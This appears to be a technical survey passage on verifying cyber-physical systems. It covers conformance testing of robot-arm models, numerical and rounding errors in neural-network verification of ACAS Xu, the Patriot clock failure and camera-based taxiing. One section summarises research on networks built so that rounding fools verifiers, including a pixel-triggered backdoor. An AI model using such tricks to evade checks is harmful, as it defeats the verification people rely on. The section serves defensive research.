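The stochastic bound has a gap in its proof as well. For one state and one input, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that the average of n repeats misses the true average by more than δ:

P(miss > δ) ≤ variance / (n δ²).

Sangeerth and colleagues derive this for a given pair of state and input. They note that it holds with the same probability for each pair and conclude that all the constraints hold together with that probability, but this doesn't follow. In a raffle with 100 tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but the chance that every ticket loses is zero. A controller designed with γ relies on the bound wherever the robot goes, so the guarantee must cover all pairs together.

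The TurtleBot calculation allows a failure probability of 0.28% for each average position, and there are many state-input pairs. Covering the state space at the stated spacing takes at least 4.9 million states, each with 441 inputs. Repeating every pair a thousand times would take about two trillion simulator steps, too many for the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. Perhaps the researchers varied only the heading, since the floor is the same everywhere. That would still leave about 80,000 pairs, and the bound might be wrong at 0.28% of them, or 224 pairs.

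This can probably be fixed. Keeping the summed failure probabilities of 80,000 pairs below 5% would take about 4,500 times as many repeats under Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes almost nothing about the noise. If the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, 84 repeats per pair would be enough, fewer than the 1,000 already made. The researchers mention sharper inequalities of this kind as future work. So the TurtleBot's bound on the average may well be correct at every grid point, but the published argument does not prove it.

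Even a repaired proof would cover only the difference between two pieces of software. All three papers on simulation-gap functions compare a simple model with a richer simulator and assume that the simulator is close to reality. If someone also bounded the one-step difference between the simulator and the physical robot, the two bounds could be added. Measuring that second difference would require driving a real robot, as Akella and colleagues did, with the same limits on the number of samples and the conditions they represent.

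## A robot arm whose measured motions are checked against its hybrid model

Akella and colleagues enlarged their robot's model by the largest one-step error they had sampled, but this did not show how errors build up over a whole run. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich instead enlarges a model until it contains complete recorded runs. In 2024 the group did this for robot arms that strike a board, where the motion changes abruptly on contact.

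### What each conformance relation transfers

A conformance relation compares the plant and the model when both start in the same state and receive the same inputs. An output trace is the sequence of measured values from one run.

| Relation | Requirement | What carries over to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | At each time step, the model's reachable set contains every output the plant can produce at that step | Safety properties, which forbid certain outputs at certain times |
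| Trace conformance | For each output trace of the plant, a single run of the model matches it from start to end | Also properties that link different times, such as "the force drops within 0.1 seconds of every contact" |
| Simulation conformance | A single run of the model matches the plant's internal states as well as its outputs | Also properties of the states |
| Closeness in time and value | Model and plant runs differ by at most τ in time and ε in value | Properties that the model satisfies with enough margin |

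*Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys these and other relations. Closeness suits models that predict only one behaviour for each input. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that industry mostly uses such models, and a single predicted behaviour can't cover all the behaviours of a plant that varies. In their definition, every point on one trajectory must have a matching point on the other, within τ in time and ε in value, after the same number of mode switches. If ε is 2 mm and the simulated arm always stays more than 2 mm from an obstacle, the real arm never touches it. Similarly, a deadline met in simulation may be missed by up to τ on the real arm.

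Abbas and colleagues test closeness by searching for a starting condition and an input that make the implementation's behaviour diverge from the model's. They give several reasons for not just checking the implementation against its specification. Some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans, and nobody writes down most of the behaviour of a complex machine. An implementation can also meet every written requirement and still do something undesirable that the model does not do.

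*Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced reachset conformance, which is both sufficient and necessary for all safety properties to transfer from the model to the plant. It is sufficient by the containment argument in the first section. It is necessary because if the plant can produce an output that the model can't, the plant violates some safety property that the model satisfies. A particular safety property may still transfer without conformance, for example if the plant leaves the model's reachable set only on the side away from the obstacle.

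### Enlarging a disturbance set until the data fit

Suppose an arm starts 10 mm above a board and moves down 2 mm per step. The model adds a disturbance of at most 0.1 mm to each step. Disturbances can add up, so the allowed deviation grows with the number of steps.

| Step | Predicted height (mm) | Measured height (mm) | Deviation | Allowed with 0.1 mm per step | Allowed with 0.15 mm per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
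| 1 | 8 | 8.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The third measurement falls outside the original set, which refutes the model unless sensor error explains the extra 0.15 mm. The model needs a disturbance bound of at least 0.15 mm to contain all three measurements.

The enlarged model is reachset-conformant with this record but can't reproduce it. Every run of the model moves at least 1.85 mm per step, but the arm moved only 1.65 mm in the last step, so this property of the model doesn't hold for the arm. Reachset conformance doesn't detect this mismatch because it checks each step separately and ignores how the position at one step limits the position at the next. Trace conformance would require a disturbance bound of 0.35 mm.

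The engineer could also have attributed the deviations to a sensor error of up to 0.45 mm, but this would widen the set by 0.45 mm at each of the three steps, for a total of 1.35 mm. The disturbance bound of 0.15 mm widens the sets by only 0.90 mm in total. If the deviation of 0.45 mm had occurred at the first step, a sensor error would have explained it with less widening, because a disturbance that large would accumulate over the later steps.

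A computer can make this choice for many runs and many sources of uncertainty at once. In the procedure of Lützow and Althoff, the engineer:

1. writes down a nominal model, from physics or from a fit to data
2. adds uncertainty to the starting state, the dynamics and the measurements, wherever the model may be wrong
3. subtracts the nominal prediction from every measurement in every run
4. finds the uncertainty sets that contain all these deviations and make the reachable sets as small as possible
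5. adjusts any unknown physical parameters and repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping the best result.

The containment conditions and the total size are both linear in the set widths, so step 4 is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. Unlike the set-membership method for linear plants, the procedure does not need a noise limit in advance.

### Two arms and a wooden board

Althoff's group had already worked on reachset-conformant models of real robots. Liu and Althoff (2018), in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*, argued that no model, however accurate, replicates a robot exactly, and that this matters when people work beside the robot. Later work covered position control and limits on impact forces. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, were the first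 to include mode switches in a conformant robot model.

The researchers used two arms with three joints each, robot A with a reach of 76 cm and robot B with a reach of 104 cm. The model is a hybrid automaton, a set of modes that each have their own equations, with rules for switching between them. In the free-motion mode, the controller makes the arm respond to commands like a mass on a spring with a damper. The contact mode adds the force of the board, which acts as a much stiffer spring with its own damper. The model switches to contact mode when the tip reaches the height of the board and back to free motion when the tip leaves it.

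Each mode has a set of possible disturbances and a set of possible measurement errors. Each switch between modes also has an uncertainty set, which the model adds to the state right after the switch to cover effects of the impact that neither mode describes.

The arms struck the board at seven vertical speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, with random sideways motion and tilting. Each arm ran each two-second command five times, while sensors recorded 2,000 readings per run. To build a model, Tang and Althoff split each run at the times when the nominal model switched modes. A linear program then found the smallest sets for each mode, and an outer search adjusted physical parameters such as stiffness and board height. With ten runs, solving the linear program took 4 to 13 minutes, depending on the method. By comparison, conventional testing of a contact task can take several hours after even a minor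 change.

| Runs used to build the model | Runs checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A: 10 at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | Robot A: 15 new runs at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s | All measurements inside |
| The same 10 | Robot A: 5 new runs at 0.25 m/s | Some measurements outside |
| The same 10, plus 1 at 0.25 m/s | Robot A: 10 runs at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s | All measurements inside |
| The same 10, plus 1 of robot B at 0.2 m/s | Both robots: 20 runs at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | All inside, except robot B's height at 0.1 m/s, by less than 0.2 mm |

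The last two checks include some of the runs used to build the models. Even so, it is impressive that one extra run was enough to extend the model to a higher speed and almost enough to extend it to a different robot.

The model failed at 0.25 m/s because the impact tilted the robot's mounting. Both arms are built for speeds up to 0.2 m/s, and the ten slower runs had not shown an effect that large. The model has no variable for the mounting, so after the extra run the program accounted for the tilt by enlarging the model's uncertainty sets. For example, the allowance for errors in measured force during contact grew from ±154 to ±240 newtons.

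These margins are wide, given that the study's example safety limit is 300 newtons. Tang and Althoff narrowed the force margin to ±89 newtons by giving force twice the weight in the optimisation, but this widened other sets. They suggest using both models, one to verify positions and the other to verify forces.

### Small timing errors at contact

Contact is hard to model partly because small errors in position or timing cause large errors in force. If the real board is 1 mm higher than the modelled one and the arm approaches at 0.2 m/s, the real arm makes contact 5 milliseconds before the modelled arm does. With the stiffness and damping that Tang and Althoff identified for robot A, the contact force immediately jumps to 35 newtons and reaches about 65 newtons by the time the modelled arm touches the board.

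A hard bounce is worse. If a ball hits the floor at 4 m/s and rebounds at the same speed, a model that predicts the bounce a millisecond late has the velocity wrong by 8 m/s during that millisecond. Predicting the bounce time more accurately makes the error briefer but no smaller. A switch can also send the plant and the model to different outcomes. An arm that comes down near the edge of the board may hit it in reality but miss it in the model, and their motions then differ greatly.

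Closeness in time and value tolerates the late bounce, because with a τ of one millisecond, each point just before or after the real bounce has a matching point in the model's run. Reachset conformance instead compares values at the same time, so the reachable set near the bounce must include both the falling and the rising ball.

The models of robot A show some of this drawback. In one of them, the vertical speed just after contact may vary by ±0.11 m/s, more than half the highest normal approach speed. The way Tang and Althoff split the runs probably contributes. If the real arm touches the board later than the nominal model does, the program treats the arm's last few free-motion readings as contact data and has to account for their zero force.

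### Recorded runs can refute conformance but not prove it

A single reading outside the reachable set refutes conformance unless sensor error can explain it, while readings inside the set show only that the model fits those readings. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, therefore describes the group's software as transferring verification results to "all previous observations" of a system.

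The model was built to fit all 20,000 sets of readings from the arm's ten original runs, yet the arm still deviated from the model's predictions at 0.25 m/s. The 15 new runs at intermediate speeds are better evidence because the program had not used them. If these runs were independent, they would rule out failure rates above 18% at 95% confidence for the same arm, board and range of speeds. The 2,000 readings within a run can't count as separate trials because each is nearly the same as the one before.

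The brake study's formula from the first section doesn't give a useful probability here either. The uncertainty sets for contact alone have 28 fitted parameters, so with ten runs the formula's lower bound on expected coverage is below zero.

### Conformance guarantees for smooth models

In November 2026, Lützow and colleagues published ConfID, a method that identifies uncertainty sets for reachset, trace or simulation conformance with the same kind of linear program. The engineer supplies a nominal model, which may be nonlinear. ConfID linearizes this model around each predicted run and adds uncertainty to account for the approximation error.

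The method also gives a lower bound on the identified model's coverage, which is the probability that the model will conform to a new run. It uses the bound of Campi and Garatti from the previous section, with d equal to the number of fitted set widths. For a pendulum with five widths, 500 recorded runs guarantee at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. The guarantee assumes that the recorded and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution. In 2,400 simulated trials of a 99% confidence bound, coverage fell below the bound 5 times; up to 24 would have been acceptable.

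ConfID also allows the relations to be compared on equal terms. The simulated pendulum was 5% longer than its model. The reachset-conformant model contained 99% of new runs at every step but reproduced none of them as complete traces, whereas the trace-conformant model reproduced 98%. For a simulated quadrotor, trace conformance made the sets only 1% larger on average, while simulation conformance made them 67% larger.

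ConfID weakens the case for reachset conformance, which Lützow and Althoff had earlier preferred partly because methods for trace conformance mostly gave only approximate results. ConfID needs fewer unknowns for trace conformance, because one sequence of disturbances has to explain the whole run, whereas reachset conformance allows a separate explanation for each step. In one quadrotor problem, the trace program took about 5 seconds on average and the reachset program took 98. For smooth systems like these, an engineer can get guarantees about properties that link different times with almost no extra computation.

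The researchers also tested ConfID on recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. The trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of new recordings, above the guaranteed average of 97%. Each recording was a window of about half a second, drawn at random from the same 34 trajectories as the training data, so the figure does not cover new kinds of motion. The figure also applies to filtered signals sampled every 0.1 seconds, and the contact force in the example above builds up much faster than that.

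ConfID does not yet handle contact, because it requires equations whose slopes change smoothly, which rules out the switch between contact and no contact. Even the robot's friction caused trouble, because it changes direction steeply as a joint passes through zero speed. For some models, the bound on the approximation error then grew without limit over several steps.

### Joining conformant component models

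A robot or car has many components, often from different suppliers, and recording enough runs of the whole machine is expensive. In their brake study, also from November 2026, Lützow and colleagues prove that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, the model of the assembled system is too, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Engineers can therefore model the components separately.

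The proof for two components in series starts from the fact that the first model's reachable set contains the first component's real output. The second model takes this whole set as its input, so the real input is included. Since the second model is conformant for that input, its reachable set contains the real output of the system. In a feedback loop, the same argument applies one time step at a time, which requires the input at each step to depend only on earlier outputs. The engineer also has to know how the components are connected, or at least have a set that contains every possible effect of the connection.

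The researchers tried this on the car brake. They treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure, then fitted a separate physical model that predicts braking torque from pressure. They enlarged both models until each contained the data from all eight tests. Feeding the network's output into the physical model gave a conformant model of the whole brake without further fitting.

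The combined model had wider reachable sets than a model fitted to the whole brake at once. The researchers had based the whole-brake model on physical knowledge of how the pressure builds up, and had fitted its pressure and friction uncertainties together to keep the sets small. In other systems, joining models can also widen the sets because the proof passes a separate set of possible values from one model to the next at each time step. For example, if the second component responds to how fast the pressure changes, and the pressure lies between 50 and 54 bar at every step, the second model has to allow for jumps of up to 4 bar between steps, even if the real pressure changes slowly. A safety proof that uses wider sets is still valid, but it is harder to obtain.

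The assembled model can miss a new run only if at least one component model misses it, so its expected miss rate is at most the sum of the bounds for the components. The two brake models have 21 fitted uncertainty widths between them, so an expected coverage of 99% would take 2,099 runs of each component.

Each component's tests must also resemble the conditions it meets in the assembled system. All eight brake tests used the same constant pressure command of 54 bar, so even thousands of repetitions would give no guarantee for a driver who pumps the pedal. Design changes cause a similar problem. When the researchers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed for. They needed only one new test to enlarge the uncertainty sets to fit that run, but they would need many more tests of the modified brake for a new statistical guarantee.

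## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and the arithmetic of its verification

A proof about a controller can be wrong even when the equations are correct, because a computer usually solves them only approximately and the program that runs the controller rounds its numbers. Both errors can affect proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose neural-network version is a standard test case in verification research. Researchers have proved many properties of its networks, but the same networks can still steer an aircraft into a near-collision in closed-loop simulations.

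### From equations to simulator output

Time-stepping error arises because a simulator jumps from one instant to the next. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, in units where its position x changes at the rate v and its speed v changes at the rate −x. Its energy is proportional to x² + v² and never changes. A common method, implicit Euler, computes each step of length h from the rates at the end of the step:

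x_new = x + h·v_new, v_new = v − h·x_new.

Solving these for x and v and adding the squares shows that each step divides the energy by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.01, a 100-second simulation takes 10,000 steps, which together divide the energy by 1.0001 to the power 10,000, or about 2.72. The simulated spring therefore loses about 63% of its energy to damping that the plant lacks. Halving the step reduces the loss to 39%.

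This false damping can hide an instability. Suppose a delay in the controller feeds energy into the physical oscillation, so that its energy grows by 65% in 100 seconds. In the simulator, the energy of the same closed loop falls by 39%, so an engineer would conclude that the vibration dies out.

Rounding error arises because a computer keeps a limited number of digits, about 16 in double precision. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. The result is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 2020 if it cancels the two large terms first. In the spring simulation, rounding adds an error of roughly one part in a trillion, which is negligible beside the lost energy. Rounding error becomes serious when large numbers cancel, when a program runs for a very long time or when an attacker chooses the numbers.

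The third error comes from solvers that stop early. Implicit Euler defines the next state as the solution to an equation, which the simulator solves by repeated approximation when the machine is complicated. To save time, it may stop after a fixed number of passes. In a tall stack of boxes, ten passes may be too few to carry the effect of the top box's weight down to the floor, so the simulated stack sags.

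### Enclosing the true solution

Validated numerics replaces approximate answers with sets guaranteed to contain the true answer. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. To cover time-stepping error as well, the program widens the intervals at each step by a bound on the motion that the step formula leaves out.

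The drawback is that these enclosures can grow far too wide. Suppose the spring's x and v each start anywhere between −1 and 1. An eighth of a cycle later, the exact solution is

x_new = 0.707x + 0.707v, v_new = 0.707v − 0.707x.

Interval arithmetic puts both values between −1.41 and 1.41. After another eighth of a cycle the range is −2 to 2, and after a full cycle it is −16 to 16, although every actual state is back where it started. The range grows because intervals don't record how x and v depend on each other. x_new can reach 1.41 only if x and v both start at 1, which makes v_new zero, but the enclosure also includes a state where x_new and v_new are both 1.41. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the enclosure after 100 seconds would be about 10⁴³ times too wide.

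Taylor models avoid most of this growth. They express each value as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for everything the polynomial omits. After a full cycle the polynomials are x and v again, and only the small intervals have widened. Flow*, a tool for hybrid systems, uses Taylor models. CORA, from Althoff's group, mainly uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes that a program can rotate without widening them. CAPD, a library for computer-assisted proofs about differential equations, uses boxes that turn with the motion.

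An enclosure may still miss some errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists CORA among the neural-network verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that ACAS Xu scores every possible advisory for the current positions of the two aircraft and issues the one with the highest score. The original design stored the scores in a very large table, which engineers proposed replacing with neural networks a thousand times smaller.

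The collision-avoidance system uses 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Its inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and both speeds. The output is one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

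Most verification work on these networks proves properties of a single calculation, for example that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property doesn't account for how the aircraft move. The turn may still come too late, or the network may reverse its advice a second later. Proving closed-loop safety, which means that the aircraft never come too close during the whole encounter, requires a model of their motion.

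### Searching backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A near-collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (152 m) apart horizontally. The method works backwards:

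1. Divide all near-collision states into about 1.27 million cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
2. For each cell, compute the states from which the aircraft would arrive there one second later.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points and keep the points where the networks give the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until one lies more than 18.5 km from the intruder, where the system is not yet active.

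If no near-collision traces back to such a starting point, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding, and refine the grid if the replay is safe. Rounding makes the analysis manageable because it leaves a finite number of inputs, so they can run the networks on those inputs instead of reasoning about the internal layers.

The search usually found a near-collision in the original system within a minute. Bak and Tran describe four cases.

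| Own speed (m/s) | Intruder speed (m/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 339 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 94 m |
| 35 | 335 | The aircraft has already left the intruder's path, and the advised turns bring it back to within 77 m |
| 294 | 365 | The system keeps advising a right turn to the end, and the separation falls just below the limit |
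| 34 | 119 | The advice switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision |

In the second case, given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 1.3 km apart without any turn. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems would not reveal such a case, because it compares the total number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system that causes some near-collisions can still lower the total by preventing far more. In the fourth case, the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees, a large jump in the network's input for a tiny change in direction. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision.

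Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Of 150 million random encounters that began at different altitudes, about seven ended in a near-collision, and the aircraft itself flew no faster than 105 m/s in any of those. The backward search found the 294 m/s case in the table.

Bak and Tran proved the system with rounded inputs safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 305 to 366 m/s. The proof took 32 minutes. Those speeds are above an airliner's cruising speed, so the proof does not cover most aircraft that might carry the system. It also checks the separation between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 700 m/s can cross the entire 305 m wide near-collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time.

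The networks are compressed versions of an early prototype, so these failures need not occur in later versions of ACAS Xu. But the failures are far too large to be caused by rounding. The networks gave bad advice, and properties of single calculations did not rule it out.

### Networks that mislead their verifiers

Rounding can make even a proof about a single calculation false. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the property to be proved is usually robustness, meaning that no image within a set distance of a given one receives a different label.

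Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to answer every robustness question yes or no. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust. Then they took the nearby image with the smallest margin and changed its pixels by about 10⁻⁷ until the network's computed label changed. They tried 64 images on five standard implementations of the same network and found counterexamples to the verifier's results in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

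Zombori and colleagues assumed that the attacker designs the network, and built one with a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are at least 4 apart, so adding 1 to ω changes nothing. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the verifier's solver can add it earlier and get 0. The verifier can then treat as inactive a branch of the network that is active in use. MIPVerify failed to detect this branch with all three solvers they tried, at every setting of the basic design. An attacker could use the branch as a backdoor switched on by a single bright pixel in the corner of an image. ω is easy to spot because it is so large, but spreading it over 50 layers reduces the typical weight to about 2, and the attack still nearly always works.

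Very small random changes to the weights stop this attack. Zombori and colleagues suspect other attacks are possible, and Murray describes a later kind of backdoor that depends on the computer instead of the input. A network with this backdoor behaves differently when the machine adds numbers in a different order or with less precision. A proof for one machine therefore may not hold on another, even if it correctly accounts for rounding on the first.

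Rounding errors seem to pose little danger for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers against a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. He found false certificates only for changes to the image below about two millionths, and a search at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3 found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to some neurons and subtracting its effect in the next layer. This barely changed their accuracy, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates became false. Rounding therefore matters most when approving a network from an untrusted supplier.

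### Proofs that a simple program can check

One remedy is to have the verifier write out a proof for a much simpler program to check. Suppose a verifier reports that no values satisfy

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, with x₁ at least 2, x₂ at most 1 and b at least 0.

The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never be zero. Finding the combination of equations that gives this contradiction may take a long search, but checking it takes a few multiplications. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem according to which neurons are active. Marabou proved 113 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and the proofs contained 1.46 million such contradictions. The checker rejected 77 of them because their derivations were wrong, but a slower solver with reliable arithmetic showed that all 77 conclusions were correct. Writing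 the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average.

That checker itself used rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that computes exactly and has a small core that they proved correct. The new checker is slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reports that an early version took about twice as long as the old checker when it skipped some proof steps, and about 150 times as long when it checked everything. The proofs can also become very large, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

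Exact checking removes the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents the certifier that Murray refuted. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its developers proved its code correct. It issued false certificates because the proof is about a network that also calculates exactly, while the real network rounds its results.

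A guarantee for the real network must allow for its rounding. A verifier can do this by rounding outward at every step, as in interval arithmetic, but these allowances build up from layer to layer. In Murray's tests, ERAN, a verifier of this type, certified almost no images on four of five networks in single precision, the usual format with about seven digits. Murray's method instead bounds the total effect of rounding on the output and requires the network's top score to lead by that much more. This reduced the share of certified images only slightly on five of six networks, but by 27 percentage points on the sixth. At half precision, with about three digits, neither method certified anything.

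Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) verify the network's program code directly, including its rounding, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Murray notes that existing tools solve few of their benchmark problems, the largest of which has 170,000 parameters. Jia and Rinard suggest instead restricting the network to coarsely spaced numbers, so that rounding to the nearest permitted value removes any error. They add that researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

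### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery nearby had not fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted clock time.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds. One tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers could only approximate it. Each count added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second, and the total grew for as long as the system ran. After detecting a missile, the radar searched only a limited area around the missile's predicted next position, and the clock error shifted that area.

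| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot lost its target after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. If the software had converted all its clock times the same way, the errors would have largely cancelled when it subtracted one time from another, so it presumably converted some of them differently.

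The engineers had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a 20% shift of the search area after 8 hours, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run it for that long. They did not use the data to calculate when the system would fail. A message on 21 February warned of "very long run times" without specifying how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

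An interval calculation would have shown that the clock error grows with running time. As with Ariane's velocity variable, a proof would have required the engineers to state the missing limit, here a maximum running time.

### Contact equations that no enclosure repairs

An enclosure can in principle bound the errors from time-stepping, rounding and stopping solvers early, because there is a true solution to enclose. Contact between objects is a different problem, because common robot simulators deliberately replace the equations for rigid contact with others. In rigid contact, the gap between two surfaces and the force pushing them apart are never negative, and at least one of them is zero. These rules make velocities jump on impact, and with friction they can have several solutions or none. MuJoCo and similar simulators soften the rules by letting objects overlap slightly while a force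 pushes them apart, which makes a solution easier to compute.

If a simulator treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1 kg block at rest on it sinks about 1 mm. If the simulator also uses implicit Euler with steps of 0.01 seconds, the block's bouncing loses half its energy at every step in contact. A validated solver would remove this false damping, but it would still put the block about 1 mm inside the floor, because that is the correct solution of the softened equations.

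Softened friction can change whether an object moves at all. Suppose the simulated friction grows in proportion to sliding speed up to 1 mm/s and is constant above that. If a block on a slope needs half the maximum friction to stay in place, the simulated block creeps downhill at 0.5 mm/s, or 30 cm in ten minutes, while a real block does not move. An engineer could prove that the block clears a 20 cm ledge within that time, but the proof would be correct only for the simulator. The engineer can measure the real contact to find the size of the discrepancy, then add it to the uncertainty set, as Tang and Althoff did for their robot arms.

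## An aircraft taxiing by camera: guarantees with learned perception

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, so engineers can state exactly which inputs a proof covers, but nobody can do this for camera images. The standard example of a camera-based network is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses an onboard camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line). A simple controller steers according to these two estimates.

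### No specification for images

The requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway is easy to specify. It is harder to describe which images the camera may deliver at each position. Even the smallest version of TaxiNet, which uses grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs at 256 grey levels. Nearly all of them are noise, and a proof over all of them would probably fail because of images that no camera will take. A proof over only images of taxiways would need a definition of such images, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) acknowledges that no established method can model the range of images a system might meet. The robustness proofs for image classifiers in the previous section cover small changes to pixels, but not skid marks or a low sun.

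The network's error also depends on the scene. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) tabulates TaxiNet's estimates separately for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network was right in 964 bright images and wrongly reported a particular heading error in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and made the same mistake in 621. Training with randomized lighting and textures may reduce such errors, but it does not bound those that remain.

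However, the controller uses only the estimate, not the image, so the containment premise from the first section has to hold only for estimates. If the model allows every estimate the network can produce in each true state, a safety proof carries over even if the model represents the pixels badly. There are three main ways to describe those estimates.

### Generated images of a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as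 whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

Joining the generator to the small version of TaxiNet gives a single network that turns four numbers into an estimate and is simple enough to verify.

1. The researchers collected 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway from a flight simulator and trained the GAN on them.
2. They trained a smaller network to copy the generator, since most verification tools can't handle the original's layers.
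3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every allowed value of the latent variables.
4. They combined these bounds with the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is small. From starting headings within 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards.

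The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance in pixel values from each training image to the nearest generated one. For the generator they used, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. A generator trained differently left out large parts of the centreline dashes. The verifier could also have been run on that generator, but the proof would then have covered a runway missing those parts.

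Small pixel distances are not conclusive either, because a small change in an image can greatly change a network's output. Katz and colleagues plan to add pixel noise to the generated images. If the noise were at least as large as the greatest measured distance, the proof would cover all the training images. The proof would still not cover other weather or times of day, which they also leave to future work.

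### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a larger TaxiNet that uses colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They replaced the camera and the network together with a table of error rates. They sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it reported each band. These are the rates for heading:

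| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The rates go into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then computes the chance that the aircraft either leaves the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

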